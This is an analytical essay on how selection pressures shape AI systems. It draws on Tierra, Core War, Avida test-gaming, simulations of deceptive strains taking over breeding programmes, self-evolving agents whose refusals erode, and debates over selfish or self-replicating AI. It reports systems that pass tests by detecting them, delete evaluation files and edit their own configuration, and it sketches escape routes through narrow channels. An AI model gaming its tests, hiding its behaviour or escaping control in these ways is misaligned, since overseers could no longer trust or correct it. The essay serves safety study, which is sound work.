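The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers animal breeding a better model of AI training than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. He made the comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), replying to Yudkowsky's argument that humans did not end up pursuing what evolution selected for. If humans were bred to be friendly and to accept correction, Christiano thinks it quite plausible that they would have these traits, at least across the range of behaviour seen in people today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

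The foxes support the first part of this argument. Belyaev's team selected directly for tameness and got it, whereas natural selection never selected humans for wanting to spread their genes. The foxes are also a fairer comparison than dogs, because their breeders kept records and had a control group. But the foxes showed their tameness in tests on a farm where people provided all their food. Trut doubts that they could have survived in the wild, so they had little to gain from turning against their keepers.

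Christiano's second claim is harder to test with animals. The breeders were much cleverer than the foxes, and no fox could have worked out that its chance of having pups depended on how it behaved when a hand came into its cage. An agent as intelligent as its breeders might work this out and behave well for that reason alone. Some organisms pass tests without understanding them, but an agent that understood the test could adapt to a new one much faster. In Christiano's version, the judges are friendly breeders nearly as clever as the next generation, which should help. The process would still take many handovers, and if each had a 1% chance of letting a serious flaw through, the chance of completing 100 handovers without a serious flaw getting through would be about 37%.

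Software agents could also evolve much faster than dogs did, and a bad one could harm people far away. Developers could use this speed to run more tests. Unlike animal breeders, they can also save every ancestor, go back to an earlier generation and try to examine an agent's internal workings. These methods would all be useful while the agents were less capable than people, but like Belyaev's cages, they depend on the breeder's control over the population.

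The fox experiment took 45,000 foxes to produce the 100 tame ones left in 1999, and the institute covered most of its expenses by selling the pelts of foxes it removed from the breeding herd. In a similar programme for agents with minds like ours, the moral objections to deleting them would apply on a very large scale.

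## Parasites, arms races and strains that pass the test

Breeders decide which agents to keep, but they can't foresee every way for an agent to succeed. If a program can gain by exploiting its neighbours, or by looking safer than it is, selection favours variants that do so. This requires no intent from the breeders or the programs. In Tierra, the first programs that exploited their neighbours usually appeared after a few million executed instructions, which took Ray's laptop less than an hour.

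### From parasites to cheats in Tierra

The first parasite came from a single copying error. Ray's original program has a pattern in the middle that marks the start of its copying routine. Flipping one bit turns that pattern into the one that marks the program's end. A program with this error measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so it copies only its first 45 into its offspring.

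The offspring has no copying routine, but its search for one extends a few hundred instructions into the surrounding memory. If it finds a neighbour's routine there, it runs that. The neighbour loses nothing directly, though it now has to compete with a program little more than half its length. Ray describes several later stages:

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
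| Original | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the first parasites can't live off it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Can live off resistant hosts |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Copies itself, and makes parasites copy it too |
| Social hyperparasite | 61 | Copies itself only beside similar programs |

When Ray ran the first parasite with the original program, the two coexisted indefinitely. When he put the parasite between two resistant hosts, it reproduced a little and then disappeared. The later parasite differed from the first by a single change that replaced one instruction with seven. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length against the resistant host, and none could invade.

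Hyperparasites not only resisted parasites but also took over their processors. When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine loads the hyperparasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which makes copies of the hyperparasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction.

The remaining programs were close relatives, and relatedness favours cooperation. Social hyperparasites evolved that saved space by passing control to one another. But a cheat between two cooperating neighbours could capture control as it passed and use it to copy itself.

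"I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger. He had not rewarded exploitation, but he had let programs run each other's code, and every entry in the table after the original program depended on that.

### An arms race between programs

In an arms race, rivals keep adapting to each other's adaptations. The Red Queen hypothesis in biology holds that species have to keep evolving just to hold their place among others that are also evolving. It is named after a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to produce an arms race in Core War, a programming game from 1984.

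Core War places rival programs, called warriors, in a shared memory that typically has 8,000 cells. It runs the warriors in turn, one instruction at a time. Warriors can overwrite one another's code, and the aim is to crash the others and be the last one running.

In the experiment, a battle between *N* warriors was worth *N* points, distributed evenly over time and split at each moment among the warriors still running. In a duel, if one warrior crashed halfway through, it would get 0.5 points and its opponent 1.5.

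The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. MAP-Elites kept the best warrior of each behavioural type. The champion of each round joined a list of opponents that warriors in later rounds had to fight.

For comparison, the researchers also evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Between them, the evolved warriors beat 89% of the human-written warriors and tied with another 7%. A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% on average. But the evolved warriors were specialists, and each beat or tied with only 28% of the human-written warriors on average.

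As the arms race went on, the champions across 96 runs beat or tied with a growing share of human-written warriors they had never faced. One evolved warrior beat 80% of them. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained as varied as before.

Progress depended partly on keeping old opponents. When champions had to beat only the previous champion, the runs produced many circular rivalries, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Testing champions against up to ten earlier ones reduced the number of circular rivalries by 77%. Similarly, old faults might return if breeders drop safety tests once agents pass them.

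The trend towards similar behaviour was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. Earlier champions stayed fixed, whereas Tierra's hosts and parasites could evolve together. The experiment does show that an arms race can make hostile programs effective against opponents they have never encountered. It can't show that hostility would evolve without being rewarded, because Core War rewards making opponents crash.

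### When the opponent is a test

A test can also become one side of an arms race. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators. He was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving faster reproduction.

After each mutation, Ofria's system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level at first, then began to climb. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to not copy themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main population.

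He changed the test inputs to resemble those of the normal environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved to vary their behaviour at random, so some passed by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the population itself and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

The organisms didn't have to understand the test, because selection spread mutations that happened to stop them from copying themselves there.

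In another case from the collection, GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. One of them had deleted the files, so the test had nothing to compare and gave perfect scores to that program and its peers.

In the other case, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experiment always alternated food and poison, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

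Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so we can't tell from their collection how often such things happen. It also includes only failures that somebody noticed, which would leave out a strain that passed its test and caused no visible trouble.

### How an undetectable strain could take over

A simple model shows what such a strain could do to a breeding programme. Suppose 10% of a million agents are docile and always pass the safety test. One agent is unsafe but also always passes. The rest are unsafe, and each round of testing catches 90% of the ones still left in this group. No agents reproduce until testing is over.

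| Rounds completed | Docile | Unsafe, usually caught | Unsafe, never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 899,999 | 1 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 90 | 1 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 0.9 | 1 |

After six rounds, 99.998% of the survivors are docile, and the undetectable strain is about as common as the other unsafe agents that remain. More rounds of the same test would remove those other agents but never the undetectable strain.

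The survivors now reproduce, and the undetectable strain does so 10% faster than the docile agents. After *t* generations, the ratio of undetectable to docile agents is

1.1ᵗ / 100,000

This reaches 1 when *t* = ln(100,000)/ln(1.1), or about 121 generations. The breeders would see little wrong for most of that time, because the strain makes up only about 1% of the population after 73 generations and 10% after 98. After 144 generations, it makes up about 90%.

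The strain's initial rarity matters much less than its reproductive advantage. If it were a thousand times rarer, it would need only about 72 more generations to draw level. Starting from its original rarity but with an advantage of 1%, it would need about 1,157 generations. With no advantage, it would stay at around one in 100,000, apart from random fluctuations. If pretending to be docile slowed its reproduction, it would dwindle.

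Chance could also end the takeover early. Suppose the number of offspring per agent follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of 1 for docile agents and 1.1 for undetectable ones. A single undetectable agent's line then dies out about 82% of the time. If there are ten such agents at the start, all their lines die out only about 14% of the time. A large population is therefore riskier, because it is likely to contain more undetectable agents.

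Breeders can weaken the effect by stopping early, since the strain would still be only about one in 15,000 after 20 generations. They can also vary the tests. If a new test in each generation catches 10% of the strain before it reproduces, the strain's growth relative to the docile agents falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and it slowly declines. This works only while the tests keep catching that share, and selection would favour any variant they missed, as it did when Ofria changed his inputs.

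The 10% advantage is an assumption, but there is reason to expect some advantage. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that tools which check inputs or permissions take extra time. An agent that keeps whichever tools work fastest will tend to discard these, even without an attacker. Breeders could prevent this by counting safety as part of a tool's performance.

More elaborate simulations support parts of this account. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats each AI model as a collection of beliefs. Each belief has a score on an alignment test and a separate true value to the world, and is "deceptive" if it scores well but does harm.

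In one set of runs, 10% of the initial beliefs came from a deceptive cluster, and about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some beliefs from the other clusters also meet the definition of deceptive.

Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and slightly lowered the average true value. The best results came from combining these adaptive tests with mutation and evaluators who got steadily better at recognising true value. This reduced the deceptive share by about nine percentage points from the baseline. The simulation is too abstract to predict real rates, but it suggests that varied tests aren't enough if they all measure the wrong thing.

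*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) analyses a model in which an AI's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving evaluators. In this model, evolution increases both. Objective criteria that don't depend on human judgement could remove the pressure to deceive people, but not the pressure to exploit the scoring. For example, GenProg scored programs by comparing files, without human judgement, and a program that deleted the files still got full marks.

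### Drift in self-improving agents

Many language-model agents now change themselves between tasks, for example by saving notes or writing tools. Researchers call them self-evolving, although most experiments study individual agents rather than competing populations. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) explains how these changes can come to resemble evolution. An agent that takes an unsafe shortcut might keep no record of it, but it might also save the shortcut as a skill, score well and use it again. A model trained on the agent's work might then inherit the habit.

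In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. One coding agent refused 99% of harmful requests at first, but only 54% after it had distilled strategies from its previous work into memory. Telling it to treat these memories as reference material rather than rules raised refusals to 67%. Another system's refusals fell from 36% to 6% after it optimized its workflow for programming. Models that trained on tasks they had generated also became less safe, even when those tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful.

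The change could be abrupt. In a simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It came to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety score had collapsed. The rating, which was the search incentive, no longer matched what the business wanted.

Shao and colleagues tested agents running on eight models in 25 cases where an agent created a tool for one task and then faced a similar task. The agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. The researchers built the cases around known types of security flaw, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents act unsafely in ordinary work. The agents also rarely rejected outside code that contained hidden malicious parts.

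In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of saved skills by erasing everything between tasks except an agent's skill library. Each of 25 episodes alternated nine malicious tasks with nine related harmless ones, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session.

All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of those combinations caused harm in the new session. An unsafe step can survive because the rest of the skill is useful, much as a harmful gene can spread if it sits beside a beneficial one. In tests with one agent, checking skills both when it saved them and when it reused them cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. The researchers had supplied the malicious tasks, however, so these agents did not drift on their own.

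In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied drift without an attacker. They gave personal assistants ordinary tasks that encouraged habits such as thoroughness, then tested whether the assistants carried those habits into situations where doing so could cause harm. For instance, an assistant might disclose more about its user than the recipient needed to know.

In all but one comparison, the self-modifying assistants completed more tasks than matched assistants that couldn't change themselves. They also had safety failures that the matched assistants avoided. But Das and colleagues searched for task sequences that would produce this contrast, and began with safety tests that the unchanging assistants had passed. So their results show that harmless tasks can lead to unsafe habits, but they don't show how often this happens.

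In Ying and colleagues' bidding contests, agents with explicit permission to deceive initially behaved differently from agents given no instructions about deception, but the difference disappeared after the agents revised their strategies. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes agents in closed groups that refused dangerous requests at first but went along with them as their conversations grew longer. This is weaker evidence about evolution, because a long conversation can wear down a refusal without any selection among agents.

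These studies are good evidence that improving an agent's performance can make it less safe. Researchers detected most of the drift with safety tests, which makes it easier to deal with than Ofria's problem. None of the studies reports a lineage that evolved over many generations to behave well only during tests. The danger could grow in systems that breed from an archive of modified agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, because one agent's unsafe habit could pass to many descendants.

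### Breeding hostile strains on purpose

If hostile strains are likely to appear anyway, breeders might do better to create some first. They could evolve adversaries that try to exploit or mislead the agents they are taming, and keep the agents that resist them best. Kumar and colleagues suggest using methods like theirs to attack systems automatically, so that developers can find weaknesses before release.

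Tierra offers some support for this idea, since resistance to parasites gave no advantage until parasites appeared. Adversaries that keep evolving would also provide the varied tests that slow an undetectable strain. Breeders could save each successful adversary and keep using it in later rounds, as the champions in Core War stayed on the list of opponents.

But agents bred against one set of adversaries may fail against another. Tierra's resistant hosts kept out the first parasites and 14 of the later ones, but one parasite with the right mutation could still live off them. The Core War specialists also did badly against most warriors other than the one they had evolved to beat. Success against the adversaries used in breeding could therefore give breeders too much confidence.

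Adversaries bred to pass safety tests would themselves be the kind of strain that breeders fear. If agents in the breeding programme can exchange code or saved skills, an adversary's methods could spread to the main population. In the model above, a single undetectable agent among 100,000 docile ones was enough to start a takeover. People could also steal the adversaries and use them against other systems.

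Core War avoids much of this danger because its warriors run only on an artificial machine, in a language made for the game. Adversaries that could seriously test a general intelligence would need abilities that work outside such a machine, and would be dangerous if they escaped. Breeders could reduce the risk by recording the situations in which an adversary succeeded and then deleting the adversary. These records would form a growing set of tests, but the tests would no longer adapt when the agents did.

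## Containment, release and evolution outside the laboratory

Breeders can delete a dangerous strain only while every copy is on machines they control. If agents start reproducing anywhere else, natural selection will favour the ones hardest to remove. Ray had to deal with this danger before he ran his first program.

### Programs for a computer that doesn't exist

Ray originally wanted self-copying programs to compete directly in the memory of a real personal computer. *Artificial life* (Levy, 1992) reports that Ray planned to use an isolated computer labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. Somebody could still have carried a program out, carelessly or on purpose. In November 1988, about a year before Ray sought advice at Los Alamos, a student had released the Internet Worm, a self-copying program, onto computer networks. Ray's programs might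 have been harder to get rid of because they would have kept evolving, much as insects became resistant to DDT.

At Los Alamos, the artificial-life researchers Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer urged Ray to simulate an imaginary computer. The programs would use a machine language that worked only inside the simulation, so a program that got out couldn't run. Ray built Tierra this way. On an ordinary computer, a Tierra program is just data, like the numbers in a spreadsheet.

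Ray kept this barrier in his plan to extend Tierra across the internet. Programs had to contact other computers through the simulator, which never mutated and would pass messages only to other copies of Tierra. According to Ray's FAQ, if a program requested an address outside the network, the simulator substituted the closest address of a participating machine. Ray compared the system to email, which carries messages from malicious people without harm because the messages are only data.

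*Security* (Ray, 1995) reports that nobody at a workshop on the project thought the programs could realistically escape. The participants worried more about people, such as an intruder who might design a program that displaced the wild ones and used the volunteers' computers to crack codes. Ray objected that domesticated organisms fail in the wild, just as bananas die when planted in a rainforest. Cracking codes would slow the program's reproduction, so selection would eliminate either the program or its code-cracking. But everyone agreed that an intruder could get around this by setting up fake machines that kept flooding the network with new copies. A virtual machine doesn't prevent this attack, because the intruder's programs never have to leave it.

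The barrier can also fail if the simulator has a bug, such as one that lets an unusually long message overwrite part of the real computer's memory. A Tierra program might trigger the bug through mutation, but it would gain nothing unless the message also happened to contain working code for a real processor. Evolution is bad at solving problems when partial solutions bring no advantage, so the barrier is strong against simple replicators.

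### Sterile copies and frozen code

Ray planned to sterilize the programs he released, run them without mutation and perhaps translate them into code that customers' computers could run directly. Translation would remove the barrier of the virtual machine just as the programs left the breeders' control, so containment would then depend on sterilization and the absence of mutation.

Sterilization fails if a program can reproduce with outside help. Tierra's first parasite had no copying routine and reproduced by running its neighbour's. A released program might do the same with an ordinary file-copying tool, and people could copy a program they liked. The risk also grows with the number of copies sold. If one sterile copy in a million regained the ability to reproduce, selling ten million copies would put about ten fertile programs into customers' hands.

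Breeders might instead build in a self-destruct mechanism, but selection can remove it. Ray (1996), in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra*, describes an attempt to replace Tierra's wild programs with useful ones. Askenazi first released fast copiers that were supposed to drive out the wild programs and then kill themselves, leaving empty memory for the slower useful programs. The suicidal behaviour evolved away before the takeover was complete. Agents that can reproduce with mutations are likely to lose a kill switch in their genome in the same way if it reduces their number of descendants.

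This is a good reason to freeze the code as well, which is easy because computers can compare every copy with the original and reject any that differ. But a language-model agent can change even while its weights stay the same, because it may save notes, tools and instructions. Saved memories were enough to make Shao and colleagues' coding agent less safe. Freezing also doesn't stop selection among existing versions. If customers copy one frozen version more often than another, that version becomes more common.

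### Agents that can look for a way out

A capable agent could plan its escape rather than depend on a lucky mutation. It could read the simulator's documentation, look for mistakes and prepare an attack that brings no benefit until the last step. It could also use the channels its designers left open. Ray's comparison with email is less reassuring for such an agent, because a message can do harm once the recipient acts on it. In 2000, the ILOVEYOU worm spread by email because people opened an attachment that their computers then ran. An agent that can write to people can ask them to run code or share a password.

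Narrow communication channels slow an agent's escape but don't rule it out. Ray's first replicator had 80 instructions from a language of 32, so it can be described in 400 bits. An agent that could only answer yes or no could transmit that description in 400 answers, although somebody would have to write them down and run the result. Cutting off all communication would be safer, but then nobody could use the agent.

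*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites a study in which language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. This ability did not come from evolution, so containment can be at risk even without selection for escape.

### Whether competition breeds selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI could become dangerous through ordinary commercial competition, without escaping. AI systems differ from one another, developers keep and copy some more than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones, so Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and Hendrycks doubted that the special circumstances in which altruism evolves would apply to AIs far more capable than people. He expected companies and governments to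 give the most effective agents increasing autonomy for fear of losing to their rivals. He thought these agents would tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions may hold, but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection, then draws a conclusion that only blind, unguided selection would support. When someone controls selection, it favours the traits they want. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

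Their test for domestication is whether people control a population's reproduction. Commercial AI counts as domesticated so far, since GPT-5 didn't evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. They think domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because an army could deliberately select the most lethal ones.

Boudry and Friederich also point out that competition has sometimes made technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand much less about how it works, but they answer that breeders shaped animals and crops for centuries without understanding genetics. Breeding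 does show that people can direct selection without that understanding, but not that they can do so reliably, since, as they note, potato breeders often ended up with poisonous varieties.

The comparison with airlines works best for harms that fall on the customer. Passengers avoid an airline that might kill them, but a company whose agent wins contracts by lying to other people may never find out about the lying, or may accept it because it brings in business.

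One objection is that an intelligent agent could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because an agent would already need to be selfish to have a motive for hiding it. That is true of deliberate deception, but the organisms that passed Ofria's tests by not copying themselves had no motives, and selection still favoured them. Boudry and Friederich's other reply is better. They argue that for selfishness to build up gradually, developers would have to miss it, or fail to stop it, over many generations. Ofria did notice the problem, though he needed several attempts to fix it.

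The two sides agree that AI could become a grave danger if it reproduced without supervision. Boudry and Friederich think agents competing in this way for computing time and money could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats this point.

Boudry and Friederich add that even feral AIs might plan their own evolution, because a superintelligence would have no reason to submit to a blind process. This assumes control that a single agent might not have. An agent can plan its descendants carefully and still lose to a rival whose descendants take more resources. Planning would end that competition only if the agents could agree to limit it, or if one of them controlled the rest.

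### When a selfish trait spreads

The disagreement is easier to see with an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the value of the trait in an agent, *w* is the number of copies the agent leaves and *w̄* is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. Δ*z* is the average difference in the trait between an agent's copies and the agent itself, and E is the average over all agents. The first term measures selection, and the second measures change during copying.

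Suppose 20 of 100 agents are selfish (*z* = 1) and the rest are not (*z* = 0). If selfish agents leave three copies each and the others leave two, the average is 2.2. The covariance between *z* and the number of copies is 0.2 × 3 − 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.16, and dividing by 2.2 gives a rise of 7.3 percentage points in the selfish share. A direct count gives the same result, since 60 of the 220 copies are selfish, which is 27.3% compared with 20% before.

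| Situation | Effect of selection | Effect of copying | Selfish share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents leave three copies, others two | +7.3 points | 0 | 27.3% |
| The same, but people correct 30% of the selfish agents' copies | +7.3 points | −8.2 points | 19.1% |
| People make one copy of each selfish agent and two of each other agent | −8.9 points | 0 | 11.1% |

A selfish trait spreads if selfish agents leave more copies than others and enough of those copies keep the trait. In the second case, people have to correct more than about 27% of the selfish agents' copies to keep the trait from spreading. In the third, no correction is needed because selection already works against selfishness.

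Boudry and Friederich expect people to keep the covariance negative or close to zero, while Hendrycks expects competition to make it positive. Each could be right about a different level of selection. Suppose companies A and B run 100 agents each, and 50% of A's agents and 10% of B's are selfish, so the overall share is 30%. Both companies then select against selfishness, and the shares fall to 45% and 8%. But A's agents win more business, so A grows to 300 agents while B still has 100. The overall share has then risen to about 36%, or 143 of 400 agents.

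Selfishness fell within each company but rose overall, because the company with more of it grew faster. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much selfish agents earn for their owners after fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Regulation could therefore change the direction of selection, even if regulators never inspected individual agents.

### Which conditions today's systems meet

Today's AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions at least loosely, as Hendrycks argued, but this doesn't make them similar to wild animals. Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith in which populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. The table compares populations of software and foxes in three of these respects.

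| Population | Main source of variation | Inheritance | Who decides what reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra's programs | Random errors | Mostly from one parent | Nobody |
| Farm foxes | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | From two parents | Breeders |
| Commercial AI models | Developers' changes and training | From earlier models, including rivals' | Developers and customers |
| Agents that copy themselves unsupervised | New notes, tools or training | From the agent that made the copy, plus anything it picks up | Nobody, or the agents themselves |

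Commercial models differ from wild organisms mainly in that their developers control their reproduction. Developers can also redesign a system from scratch or borrow an idea from a competitor, which makes lines of descent harder to trace. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection has less effect when this happens. That is plausible for whole models, but a useful piece of code can still spread across models as a replicator in its own right.

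### Evolvable AI and self-copying agents

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in the journal PNAS that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to an announcement by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They call it evolvable AI. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines it as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve.

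They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. In ecosystem scenarios they expect selfish replication, which "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation" (quoted in The NESS, 2026). Tierra's parasites and cheats support the claim about cheating and parasitism. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes another of their claims, that reaching the complexity needed for further evolution may be a more critical milestone than reaching AGI. They have a point, since viruses do enormous harm without intelligence.

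Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that he condensed his objections into a commentary for the same journal. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the biologists had overstated how close it was. Müller and colleagues answered that even breeding under human control can go wrong. People have to judge a complex AI by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks, testers would need about three million representative tests without a failure.

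Müller and colleagues think that AI systems' ability to copy themselves without explicit prompting or authorisation could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They cite *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) as evidence of unprompted copying and *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026) as evidence of unauthorised copying.

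Self-copying supplies the independent reproduction that commercial models lack. But a successful copy in a test doesn't show that a population could sustain itself. Each copy needs the model's weights, a computer powerful enough to run them and enough time before somebody shuts it down. Suppose each copy attacks 20 machines before it is shut down. If 4% of the attacks succeed, each copy leaves 0.8 successors on average and the lineage dies out. If 6% succeed, each leaves 1.2, and after 20 generations there would be about 38 copies for each original. Tests of self-replication would therefore be more useful if they measured removal as well as copying. For the population to evolve, copies would also have to differ in ways that they passed on to their own copies.

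Müller and colleagues argue that because human society could collapse, regulators should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They also find it alarming that Hendrycks shares their intuition, but this agreement adds little support because their own argument draws on his. The case for precaution is stronger, since developers could set up controls now and relax them later, while a population of evolving agents might be impossible to recall.

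TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports that the experts want AI reproduction to stay under absolute, centralised human control, because evolution would exploit any weakness in partial measures. Simple replicators can exploit only the weaknesses that their mutations happen to reach, so "any weakness" is too strong for them. The claim is closer to the truth for agents that can search for weaknesses deliberately. Central control would be hard to achieve, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to copy.

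Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would cover the whole system around a model. For instance, a model that can't change might still be part of a system that copies successful agents along with their saved skills.

### Safeguards for systems that keep changing

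An assessment made before release could go out of date if the system continued to change. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this their main concern about open-ended AI, by which they mostly mean agents built on language models. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and add an estimate of risk:

*R*ₜ(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*ₜ]

*A* is something the system produces, *h*(*A*) is the harm it does, and *M*ₜ is what an observer has learned by time *t*. The observer accepts *A* as safe if its estimated risk is at most a threshold *ε*. A safety certificate fails if an early product falls below the threshold but a later one exceeds it. The definition omits a worse case, in which the observer also underestimates the later product's harm.

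Sheth and colleagues list seven risks:

- the system's behaviour becomes harder to predict as novelty accumulates;
- guidance that worked earlier stops working as the agent and its environment change;
- its values drift, or parts that are safe separately become harmful together;
- nobody can reproduce or explain how a particular result came about;
- long searches use a lot of computing for uncertain returns;
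- discoveries arrive faster than society can absorb them, and responsibility for harm becomes unclear;
- developers have to trade off speed, novelty and safety.

The first four follow most directly from continual change. Wasted computing and unclear responsibility are also problems with other AI, though open-endedness may make them worse. Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse, but they do not prove this. A better monitor, for example, might make a system safer without slowing it down.

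Their recent examples involve OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that is not fully open-ended. In one reported case, when the agent condensed its working memory, it lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting a user's emails. In another, it scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. These cases make drift in long-running agents more plausible, but neither involved selection over generations.

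The proposed safeguards fall into four groups. The first is oversight while the system runs. Monitors that need little compute would check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable monitors or to people. Some overseers might evolve alongside the system, and developers would limit its actions in the real world. The second is to constrain the search, for instance by keeping it close to behaviour known to be safe or by limiting how much complexity can increase from one product to the next. A limit on each step also needs an overall ceiling, because growth of 1% a step compounds to a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps.

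The third group would keep updating the system's values as it changed, and the fourth would keep testing it. Red teams would attack the whole process instead of a single finished model, and the tests would become harder as the system became more capable. Sheth and colleagues also suggest that one open-ended system could predict how another would develop, so that people could intervene before irreversible harm occurred.

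Sheth and colleagues propose these as directions for research and report no experiments. Some of the methods have been used elsewhere. People have guided the evolution of pictures by choosing which ones to develop further, and researchers have used open-ended methods to find prompts that make ordinary language models misbehave. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that existing ways of adjusting a model's values were mostly designed for fixed tasks. A direct test would run an evolving population for many generations with and without these safeguards, and include agents that could gain by getting around them.
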